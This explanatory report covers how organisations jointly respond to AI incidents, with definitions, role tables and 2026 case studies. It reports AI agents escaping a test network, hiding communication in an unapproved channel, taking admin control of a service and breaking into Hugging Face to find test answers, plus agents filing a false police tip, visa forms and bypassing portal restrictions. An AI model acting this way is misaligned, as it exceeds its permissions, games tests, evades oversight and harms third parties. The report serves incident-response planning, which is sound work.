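# How organisations respond together to AI incidents: participation, information sharing and joint decisions

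## What an AI incident is and why one organisation cannot handle it alone

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, threatens to cause it, or is attacked. Examples include the theft of a model, a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions, and a software agent that enters another company's computers without permission. Some incidents stay inside one organisation, and its own staff can deal with them. When an incident involves several organisations, the company that built the system, the company that hosts it, the people it harms and the public authorities each hold part of the evidence and part of the power to act. A response coalition is a group of separate organisations that coordinate to contain such an incident, limit its harm and recover from it. Computer security teams, public health bodies and nuclear regulators have long worked this way. The practice is new in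 AI, and much of its vocabulary dates from 2026.

AI incidents can be divided by the part the AI system plays. At a workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026), two staff members of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed two categories in *AI Incident Management*. In the first, AI is the object of an attack. An attacker might steal a model, corrupt its training data, or hide instructions in text that the model will read (prompt injection). In the second, AI is the subject, and its development, use (including misuse) or malfunction causes harm. Security teams have decades of procedure for attacks on computer systems, but much less for cases when a technically secure system causes harm. NIST is therefore considering a two-part revision of its main incident-response guide, one part for each category, though MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road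 Map* gives no deadline for either.

The two categories do not determine who should respond. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) pointed out that in some incidents only the attacker uses AI. The victim then needs help with an AI incident even though it may not run any AI systems.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Organisations exchange information about AI incidents for different reasons, but people often use the names for these exchanges interchangeably. The comparison here follows the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), which separates three activities along four dimensions. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

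| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Many ways, among all participants | One way, usually from industry to an authority | Depends on the context |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
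| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Information sharing is the continuing, usually voluntary exchange of safety-relevant knowledge. It does not need a triggering event. For example, a developer might brief a government body on a new capability, or tell a competitor about a way to get around a safeguard. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority that an event meeting set criteria has occurred. The law usually requires this, although a company may also report voluntarily. Incident response means containing an incident, limiting its harm and recovering from it, often before anyone understands the cause.

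Confusing the three leads to bad rules. If joining a sharing forum exposes a company to a duty to report, the company will share less. If a reporting deadline assumes that investigators have already found the root cause, the authority will receive early reports that turn out to be wrong. The third mistake, which matters most for coalitions, is to assume that an authority that collects reports can also act on them. The Frontier Model Forum warned against this assumption. A government can pass a reporting law without having engineers who can help with an incident.

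The Forum's members would carry most reporting duties, so its preference for narrow reporting criteria deserves some caution. The distinction of function is still valid without that preference. The Forum expects the "affected developer" to lead the response, with outside lawyers, forensic consultants and government agencies joining as severity requires. This arrangement is natural when someone attacks the developer, but less obviously right when the developer's own system has harmed somebody else. US agencies wrote new definitions for the second kind of incident in October 2026.

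### Control incidents and near-misses

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance from NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence. Its main audience is organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, meaning systems that pursue a goal by taking actions on their own. The agencies write "SI", for super intelligence, where others write "AI". According to ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government business, an executive order requires the term in official communications. The guidance's definitions are not limited to systems that surpass human ability.

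A control incident is an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that breach an operator's limits on a task or the measures that maintain human oversight. The limits may be explicit or implicit, so an agent can cause a control incident by doing something nobody thought to forbid. The incident need not harm an outsider. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so the agencies exclude cases caused primarily by prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor. The agencies left a common severity scale to future work and advised each organisation to set its own criteria for "significant" in the meantime.

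A near-miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Near-misses matter because they expose a weak control before anyone is harmed. They fall below the threshold for most formal reporting, and the Frontier Model Forum considers voluntary sharing a better channel for them.

The agencies compare the new term, "control incident", with the established legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which centres on danger to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information and information systems. A control incident differs in that the AI system is the source of the danger rather than its target.

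An invented case shows how the two overlap. A developer asks an agent, running on servers rented from a cloud provider, to plan delivery routes on an isolated copy of a haulage company's database. The agent finds an old password in a configuration file and uses it to enter the haulier's live system, where it rewrites the day's schedule so that its own plan will score better. As a result, two tankers of treatment chemicals never reach a water company. This is a control incident for the developer, because its agent left the task without instruction from anyone, and a cybersecurity incident for the haulier, because something entered its system and altered its records without authority. Two teams begin to investigate the same event without knowing about each other.

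Small changes to the story alter the labels:

- Suppose a stranger had planted the order to rewrite the schedule in a delivery note that the agent read. The agencies would not treat the event as a control incident, though the haulier's position would be exactly the same.
- Suppose the agent had stayed out of the haulier's computers and hired extra lorries with the developer's money. That would be a control incident outside the cyber domain, where the agencies place unauthorised financial transactions.
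- Suppose an engineer had found the live password in the test files and removed it before the agent used it. That would be a near-miss.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga criticised both the exclusion of prompt injection and the choice of audience. The exclusion leaves no legal gap, because existing cybersecurity rules already cover hijacked agents, but it is a problem in practice. The haulier cannot tell from its own logs whether anyone hijacked the agent, and the developer may need days to find out. A coalition that waited for the correct label before meeting would lose those days, so it makes sense to convene on evidence of harm and classify the event later.

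The complaint about audience is harder to answer, because the haulier was neither training nor evaluating an agent. The guidance does cover organisations in its position. According to a summary by lawyers in the National Law Review, developers should notify parties whose systems an agent compromised and share timelines and transcripts with those parties' responders. The guidance therefore deals mainly with what victims should be told, although they have response work of their own to do.

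### What each organisation can see and do

Seven kinds of organisation may each have a part in the haulage case or in a real incident like it. Their exact powers vary with national law and the contracts between them.

| Organisation | What it can see | What it can do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The agent's instructions, outputs and tool calls; its own logs | Stop the agent, pause similar ones, restrict the model, cancel its own credentials | A view inside other organisations' systems and the authority to repair them |
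| Cloud provider | Activity on the accounts, machines and networks it hosts | Isolate machines, suspend accounts, preserve records | The purpose of the activity, and the effect of a shutdown on its customer's services |
| Affected party | Intrusions, changes and losses in its own systems | Close entry points, cancel credentials, restore records, warn its customers | The identity of the system behind the damage and the means to stop it |
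| Infrastructure operator | The state of a physical service such as water or power | Disconnect equipment, use manual control or reserves, keep essential supply running | Knowledge of whether an AI system caused the disruption and whether it will recur |
| Regulator | Reports from the companies it oversees | Demand information, order changes, impose penalties | Live technical evidence and, in some cases, staff who can act on a report |
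| Security agency | Threat intelligence and reports from several victims | Warn other likely targets, give technical help, work with law enforcement | The internal records of developers and victims, unless they hand them over |
| Outside evaluator | The records that the developer provides | Check the developer's account and test its explanation | Evidence beyond the agreed scope, and any power to stop the model or repair harm |

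The developer can act fastest, but its remedy is the narrowest because stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. In the invented case, the developer's engineers can shut the agent down within minutes of an alarm, but the false schedule stays in the haulier's database, the old password still works, and the tankers are still in the wrong place. The Mitiga co-founder wrote in TechRadar that a laboratory can see what its agent called, but only the organisation at the other end can see what the call did. Mitiga sells security services, so it has a reason to stress what customers can see for themselves, but the observation follows from where the logs are kept. Remedies are also split between the two organisations, since a developer can cancel only the credentials it controls.

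The haulier has the opposite problem. Its staff can restore the schedule and change the password, but they see only a login with valid credentials, which might have come from a criminal, a former employee or somebody's software. If the agent is still running, it may return by another route. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a real case. The company, which hosts AI models and datasets, had closed the way in and rebuilt its machines but did not know which model was behind the intrusion. OpenAI (2026) later identified its own models as the source and deactivated one of them, which Hugging Face could not have done.

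According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at NIST's May workshop doubted that a cloud provider could resolve an AI incident just by switching off the servers, because an agent may have reached other tools and connected services by the time anyone isolates the machine it started from. They also noted that model providers, resellers, cloud companies and other vendors may each control some of the technical records and some of the means of repair. A shutdown can disrupt an organisation's live services. Saul (2026), who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advised organisations to work out beforehand what they can isolate without this disruption, and what the consequences of doing nothing would be. The provider cannot easily make that judgement for its customer during an emergency.

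The water company may know only that its chemicals have not arrived. There is little evidence on the role of infrastructure operators. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* brought AI companies together with operators that were adopting AI, and they tested a draft plan for collaboration. This supports including operators in preparations, but it does not show what they should do when the AI system at fault belongs to a company they have never dealt with.

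Public authorities are further from the event but can see across more cases. A security agency with reports from three hauliers might recognise a common cause where each haulier suspects a local theft of its data, and could then warn a fourth. It can do this only if the hauliers report to it. An outside evaluator may judge independently, but the evidence it can see depends on its terms of engagement. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI commissioned an analysis from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July.

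A developer can handle some incidents alone. If an agent breaks a rule inside a sealed test network and touches nothing else, the developer holds nearly all the evidence and every remedy, and it can tell others afterwards. There is a case for joint work when another organisation holds some of the evidence or has to make some of the repairs. Even then, nobody has fully settled who should do what. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed clarifying responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

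### Four things a coalition must get right

A coalition has to get its membership, information, shared picture and decisions right, and each depends on the one before. Membership comes first because a coalition can use only the evidence and powers that its members hold. An organisation outside the coalition neither contributes what it knows nor learns what the others have found. The shared picture is one maintained account of what is known, how certain it is, and what each member is doing. It depends on members releasing information in a form the others can use. Decisions depend on this account because organisations that believe different things about an incident will take conflicting actions.

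In the haulage case, a coalition without the water company would not learn that the missing tankers carried treatment chemicals. Its members would see a disrupted schedule but no threat to the water supply, and might reasonably decide to restore the records overnight when a lorry should leave within the hour. New information can also change who should be in the coalition. If the developer finds in its logs that the agent tried the same password on a second haulier, the coalition must find that haulier and reconsider its membership.

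## The Hugging Face intrusion and other late notifications of 2026

On 8 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face noticed an intruder within days but could not tell whose it was. OpenAI had the agents' records but did not know the agents had attacked anyone. The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. Their published documents show who found out what and when, and that OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face's production systems.

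### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, described several early signals. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages through an unapproved channel and reaching the internet without permission. On the same day, agents used Hugging Face users' login tokens, which were already public, to create files on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI found no evidence linking this activity to the July intrusion, and it did not state whether anyone at the company knew about it at the time. If someone did, OpenAI knew more than six weeks before the main attack that its agents were misusing Hugging Face accounts. The report records no warning to Hugging Face in May or June.

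On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using an internal software service to pass messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the service and took it down. On 5 July responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and began closing the routes they knew about. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message channel or understand its significance.

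OpenAI did tell one outside organisation promptly. On 6 July it reported a flaw in the software service to JFrog, its maker. Software security has a settled custom of reporting flaws privately to the maker so that it can fix them, but there was no equally settled custom for warning companies that escaped agents might reach next. OpenAI would also have had trouble choosing whom to warn on 6 July, because the damage its responders had just found was inside its own systems.

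OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, took this to mean that the company could have prevented the intrusion. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them, which are separate problems. On 27 June the monitoring worked and the responders found the cause, but they decided that the test could continue, and a better alarm would not have changed that decision.

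OpenAI also claimed that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is the company's assessment of its own system, on a case it already understood. Under its new procedure, OpenAI expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also plans to clarify who decides whether to stop a test and who coordinates notices to affected parties, which suggests that neither was clear in July.

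### Two investigations of the same event

The table sets the two companies' actions side by side. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's disclosure.

| Date (2026) | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents are inside part of its production systems | Does not know about the intrusion |
| By 16 July | Detects the intrusion, removes the intruder, replaces credentials, reports to law enforcement | Does not know about the intrusion |
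| 16 July | Publishes its disclosure without knowing which model was responsible | Learns that Hugging Face has had an incident, on this day or the next |
| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the incident affected its data |
| 19 July | No recorded contact with OpenAI | Receives an alert about its own systems and begins stopping the hacking tests |
| 20 July | Compares evidence with OpenAI | Finds Hugging Face credentials, calls Hugging Face, concludes that its agents were the likely source |
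| 21 July | Thanks OpenAI publicly for its collaboration | Discloses its part in the incident |
| 23–29 July | Continues a joint investigation | Shuts down the family of research models mainly responsible |
| 26 August | No new document | Publishes its technical report, on the same day as METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which probably means Monday 13 July or later. The intruder had been moving through its systems over a weekend. The company improved its alerts as part of its repairs, so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that weekend alerts had been slower, though Hugging Face did not say so. The company had removed the intruder and closed the way in before it disclosed the intrusion publicly.

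Working out what the intruder had done was harder. Hugging Face's investigators tried to use commercial AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, and did in hours what would usually take days. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. The reconstruction starts earlier than OpenAI's dates for the intrusion because it includes the stage when the agents passed through other organisations' systems.

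According to OpenAI's written report, the company first contacted Hugging Face about the incident on 17 July, to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, put this contact a day earlier, but he was working from a video of an OpenAI conference talk, so the written report is the better source. Neither company knew on either date that OpenAI had caused the incident.

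At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and they called Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account at the outside service. OpenAI concluded from these matches that its agents were probably responsible for the intrusion.

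OpenAI was partly lucky to make the connection when it did. The alert on 19 July came six days after the intrusion had ended and concerned separate activity. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI would have had no alert to investigate, and the discovery might have depended on Hugging Face recognising the server name and asking about it. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was true of the attacks on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI also acknowledged there that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its side before the two teams were in contact.

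The call on 17 July was an opportunity to make the connection three days sooner. A routine exchange of technical evidence would have been enough if Hugging Face already had the OpenAI server name, but it has not said when it found the name. The intrusion was over by then, but an exchange could have led OpenAI to stop its tests before agents attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Other affected parties could also have been warned earlier. By 28 July OpenAI had identified four accounts on four other services that its agents had used during the same incident. It wrote that it would continue to notify the owners of such services directly, but gave no dates.

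OpenAI took longer to contain the incident than to give notice of it. It blocked the hacking test completely on 20 July and reported that the related research models were shut down by 23 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. Staff then found another version from the same model family and shut it down on 29 July.

This account of contacts and decisions is based almost entirely on what the two companies have written. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune, but their remit covered only 7 to 13 July, after the last of the missed warnings and before the companies' first contact.

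### What the authorities knew

There is little public information about who told the government. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, but it did not say which agencies it told or when. At that time it could only describe an attack by an unidentified AI system. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. An unnamed person told the same outlet that OpenAI had been in contact with the US government since it learned of the breach, which would put the first contact on or soon after 20 July. OpenAI named no authority in its technical report. The FBI declined to comment, Combs (2026) reported on 23 July in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*.

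A direct call between the two companies connected their investigations, and neither company described any authority as having helped. An agency could have made the connection only if it had held evidence from both companies. Hugging Face had supplied its evidence by 16 July, but OpenAI has not said that it reported any of its discoveries from May, June and early July to a government. Whether either company had a legal duty to report is a separate question.

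### Three delays in the other cases

The Hugging Face case was unusually fast once OpenAI knew what had happened, since it told the victim on the same day. Other notifications in 2026 took much longer. It helps to separate three intervals:

- The detection delay runs from the event to its discovery by the developer.
- The notification delay runs from that discovery until the developer tells the affected party.
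- The remedy delay runs from the notice until someone has stopped the activity and repaired any harm.

On the night of 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms. The event could still count as a control incident under the US agencies' definition, which allows an operator's limits to be implicit.

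Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police, who had not known about it, on 7 October. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reported that the police then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and taken no further. The two organisations met the next day. Anthropic told the police that it had stopped the testing process after finding the tip and had added a validation step for future tests, according to FOX 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website*.

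Anthropic's models also submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department processed none. Reports disagree on the dates. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a department official who put 19 applications in August 2025 and one in May 2026. Press reports summarised in HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* agree on the May application but put the other 19 in August 2026. PJ Media is a partisan outlet, but it attributes its dates to an official of the department that received the forms. The longest detection delay was more than a year by the official's dates, but a matter of months by the other reports.

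The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House unit that oversees AI development and safety, said Anthropic discovered the various incidents in late September and notified the unit on 9 October. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quoted the unit's statement. PJ Media reported that Anthropic had contacted officials about the visa applications on 8 October. HuffPost reported that Anthropic also extended a ban on live internet access to all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

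In a similar case in June, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and got around its access restrictions. OpenAI notified the Australian authorities on 10 September, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, and said it had found no sign of access to patient records. The agent reportedly entered on 18 June and OpenAI reportedly learned of it in August, but neither date is confirmed.

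Breaches involving Google's Gemini models in May belong in the same comparison, but the dates of detection, notification and remedy are unknown.

| Case | Detection delay | Notification delay | Remedy delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 9 days, from 11 to 20 July; Hugging Face itself needed 5 days at most | None: same day | Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion; OpenAI stopped the main model 5 days after the notice |
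| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 44 to 74 days, if the agent entered on 18 June and OpenAI found out in August | 10 to 40 days, if OpenAI found out in August | Unknown |
| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 72 days, from 18 July to 28 September | 9 days, to 7 October | Anthropic stopped the tests after finding the tip; exact date unknown |
| State Department (Anthropic) | About 13 months for 19 applications and 4 to 5 months for one, on the official's dates | Less than 3 weeks, from late September to 8 October | The activity had ended before the notice, on an unknown date |
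| Gemini breaches (Google) | Unknown; the breaches took place in May | Unknown | Unknown |

The notification dates in the table are more reliable than the discovery dates. A recipient can confirm when a notice arrived, as the Philadelphia police did, but usually only the developer knows when it first discovered an incident, so the notification delays rely on the developer's account. The table also omits incidents that no one has found yet, so typical detection delays are probably longer than those shown. More cases are likely to appear. In late September OpenAI had already notified dozens of third parties and expected its review of agent activity to take months, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI agents accessed US government sites*.

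### Which delays a standing coalition could have shortened

A standing coalition is one whose members have agreed on contacts and procedures before an incident. Its most obvious use is to shorten the notification delay, but that would have saved little time in Philadelphia. Of the 81 days between the false tip and the call to the police, 72 passed before Anthropic knew there was anything to report. During that time, Anthropic had a record of the tip in a transcript that nobody had reviewed, and the police department had one in its spam. Neither had noticed the tip, so neither could have called a coalition meeting about it.

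The order of Anthropic's search explains some of the wait. In a passage that PJ Media quoted, the company said it began reviewing transcripts in July, starting with its hacking evaluations. It widened the review to other tests in which a model could have reached the internet, and looked for serious incidents before milder ones. That order was sensible, and a coalition would probably have endorsed it, but it meant that Anthropic reached a false tip to the police late in the review.

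Anthropic discovered on 28 September that its model had sent the police a false lead, but took nine days to notify them. Its transcript did not show what the police had done with the tip, and as far as Anthropic knew, detectives had been following it for ten weeks. The police website had in fact treated it as spam, but only the police could check that. A developer that cannot see the effect of an agent's action has a strong reason to notify quickly, even when the action looks minor. With a named contact at the department, Anthropic could have asked about the tip on the first day.

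The visa applications follow the same pattern over a longer period. By the official's dates, a standing contact could have saved less than three weeks out of about 14 months. The State Department was poorly placed to detect the problem itself, since it could not tell from an incomplete application that a machine had sent it.

A coalition might have made more difference in the Medicare case. If the reported dates are right, OpenAI knew about the access for between 10 and 40 of the 84 days before it told the Australian government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had not disclosed the wider set of incidents as fast as it would have liked because its staff had to analyse petabytes of agent logs and coordinate with the affected organisations. Agreeing on contacts and procedures in advance would reduce the coordination work. It would do little to reduce the log analysis,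 although an established relationship makes it easier to send an early warning and state that the analysis is unfinished.

On 9 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force tried to shorten the notification delay by telling AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities and repair any harm. It announced Anthropic's disclosure the same day. PJ Media noted that the statement specified no penalty for a company that fails to report. Even with penalties, in July or August Anthropic could not have reported the false tip, because it had not found it yet.

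A coalition could have helped in two ways in the Hugging Face case, although there was no notification delay to remove. An agreed exchange of technical evidence might have connected the investigations on 17 July. Arrangements made in advance could have given Hugging Face's investigators access to commercial models that would accept attack logs. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which relaxes some restrictions for approved defenders, only after the two teams had connected. Hugging Face saw one advantage in having to work without the commercial models, because no stolen credentials or attack data left its machines.

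A coalition might still improve detection, because outsiders can find incidents that a developer has missed. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion before OpenAI did. In September, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit organisation, identified unusual agent activity on US government websites by studying public records that the agents had left as they browsed. They alerted OpenAI, which confirmed some of the episodes, according to Exame's *Agentes da OpenAI acessaram sites do governo dos EUA sem autorização* (2026). A coalition that pools such findings would give outsiders somewhere to send their evidence. It would still need the developer's records. Transluce could not attribute all the activity it found to OpenAI, and Hugging Face could not identify its intruder by itself.

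Developers could also help each other detect incidents sooner by sharing warnings before anyone is harmed. By late May an OpenAI team had seen agents get around restrictions to reach the internet. If other developers had heard about this, they might have started searching their own transcripts before July. But someone at OpenAI would first have had to recognise that the activity was worth sharing, and in early July the company's incident leaders still did not understand what the agents were doing.

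## Choosing the members and giving them roles

If a coalition simply invites the best-known organisations in AI, it may have plenty of expertise and nobody who can cancel a stolen password. A safer method starts from the actions an emergency might require and works back to the organisations that can take them:

1. List the actions that might be needed to contain the incident, limit its harm and recover from it.
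2. For each action, name the organisation that can perform it, and a substitute if there is one.
3. For each action, name the organisation that holds the evidence someone would need before ordering it.

Planners can easily forget to ask about evidence. The organisation that can act often has no way of knowing that it should.

### A worked example

In a fictional case, a developer called Alder is testing an agent on machines it rents from a cloud provider. The agent is supposed to work inside a copy of a bank's payment system. It leaves the test network, finds a leaked access key for a model made by a second developer, Birch, and uses that model to write attack code. It uses the code to enter the real bank's systems, where it creates 40 payment orders and leaves a program running in the bank's cloud account. Twelve of the payments have gone out by the time the bank's fraud team notices.

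| Action | Who can perform it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | Alder, or the cloud provider if Alder does not respond | The bank's logs show the intrusion; Alder's records link it to the agent |
| Cancel the leaked key | Birch | Alder's transcript shows the agent using it |
| Isolate the program in the bank's account | The bank or the cloud provider | The bank knows which payment services share the account and would stop too |
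| Hold the 28 unsent payments | The bank | Alder's transcript lists the orders that the agent created |
| Recall the 12 sent payments | The receiving banks, through the payment network's operator | The bank has the payment references |
| Warn other likely targets | A security agency or the banks' own information-sharing centre | Alder, Birch and the bank each hold some traces of the agent |

The table adds organisations that nobody would have listed at the start. Only the receiving banks can return the money, and the quickest way to reach them is through the payment network's operator. Birch has done nothing wrong and may not know that anything has happened, but the agent can keep using Birch's model until Birch cancels the key. Evidence also makes some actions less disruptive. Without Alder's transcript, the bank could still stop the false payments by holding every payment, but this would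 disrupt all its customers.

To check the list, planners can cross out each organisation in turn and see which actions become impossible or unsafe. If nothing changes, that organisation probably needs to be kept informed rather than made a member. Planners can repeat this for several incidents, and the organisations that are needed repeatedly are the natural permanent members.

The method covers only actions that planners think of. A list drawn up before the Hugging Face intrusion might well have omitted the four other services whose accounts OpenAI's agents used. The coalition therefore has to repeat the method during an incident, as the evidence changes.

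### Finders, coordinators and defenders

Choosing the members still leaves open who receives the first report and who passes it on. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 experts and then proposed three roles for this in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. Dual-use capabilities are abilities of an AI system that could seriously threaten public safety or security but may also have defensive uses.

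- A finder identifies the capability. Finders include developers' own testers, evaluators under contract, independent researchers and government testers.
- A coordinator collects reports, sorts them by urgency and passes the important ones on. O'Brien and colleagues preferred a government body but thought a non-governmental one possible.
- A defender takes steps to reduce the harm. Defenders include government agencies, AI companies, cloud providers and specialists such as DNA synthesis companies.

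The scheme borrows from the custom of reporting software flaws privately to their makers. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a developer finds partway through training that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA. CISA verifies the finding and alerts the National Security Council while the developer tightens its security. Agencies then use the model to find weaknesses in infrastructure and repair them. A year later, a hostile state attacks with a similar model and achieves little. The scenario makes the roles clear, but its outcome is invented and so isn't evidence that the scheme would work. The defenders also have a year to prepare, while in a real incident they may have only an hour.

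One organisation may have several roles in an actual incident. In July 2026, Hugging Face was both finder and defender, and OpenAI was also a defender. Neither company described anyone acting as coordinator.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts the three roles to AI systems that developers use internally, and extends the reports to include stolen models and signs that a system is avoiding oversight. The coordinator would consider how far the harm could spread, whether a compromise is confirmed, and whether other developers have reported similar signals. It would then send the report to one of four standing groups of defenders, which cover cyber threats, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each group would agree its immediate measures in advance.

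Mehta estimates the possible spread of harm from a model with a formula:

Effective Compute-at-Risk = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy and R is its reach into other systems, both scored from 0 to 1 relative to the most extreme system in the industry. The formula multiplies these terms, so a very capable model in a sealed test environment scores almost zero. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be in such an environment in July, so a coordinator relying on the formula might have given a report about them low priority. Mehta partly addresses this problem by setting a minimum R for highly capable models and rescoring a model when its reach changes, but rescoring works only if somebody notices the change and tells the coordinator.

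The two proposals differ over who should respond to a loss of control. O'Brien and colleagues expected the developer to lead the immediate response, since it can contain or withdraw the model. Mehta wants the group handling a loss-of-control report to be independent of the developer that submitted it. These positions are compatible if the coalition separates containing the model from checking that it is contained. Alder's engineers should stop Alder's agent, and someone outside Alder should decide whether it has stopped.

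Neither scheme has the legal backing it would need. Mehta suggested two parts of the US Commerce Department as joint coordinators: the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI systems. Neither body can require companies to report AI incidents, so Mehta proposed a voluntary pilot.

### Four possible hosts

A standing coalition needs a host to keep the contact list, maintain secure channels and convene the members. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and other fields to rank what AI security most needs, and found considerable demand for this kind of work. Sharing information about threats and incidents came second for importance, and developing response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's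 authors work for security firms that could profit from its recommendations, though more obviously from those on testing and auditing than from these two.

| Host | Members | Powers | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), led by CISA | AI companies, organisations that use AI, security firms, US and foreign agencies | Can convene members, analyse reports and warn others; participation is voluntary | Concentrates on cybersecurity; CISA has lost staff and partnerships |
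| Industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Six large AI companies, some of which also run cloud services | Members can stop their own models and isolate machines they host | No public authorities, few likely victims, no small developers |
| AI information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) | Whoever its charter admits, possibly both developers and users of AI | Could collect, analyse and circulate warnings | Would depend on members to act, and would have to earn their trust |
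| Gold Eagle, announced by the White House in July 2026 | AI, security and infrastructure companies, open-source groups, federal agencies | Can check software flaws, rank them and coordinate repairs | Does not handle active incidents; cannot order repairs |

CISA founded JCDC in 2021 so that companies and agencies could plan and carry out cyber defence together. JCDC's AI playbook, published in January 2025, tells members how to share information on incidents and flaws in AI systems and what CISA may do with that information. According to CISA, about 150 specialists helped shape the playbook in two exercises hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI. JCDC therefore has the most relevant preparation of the four hosts. But an incident such as Anthropic's false murder tip to the Philadelphia police does not fit easily into a cybersecurity playbook.

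Members of the Frontier Model Forum have already agreed to share information about risks. In the fictional case, the Forum could reach Alder and Birch quickly if both were members, but it would have no established way to reach the bank. The bank would be easier to reach through an ISAC. These centres grew up in particular industries, and banks have had one since 1999, so the bank probably already belongs to one. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an ISAC for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. It could include companies that use AI as well as those that make it, but a warning from it would not by itself stop an agent.

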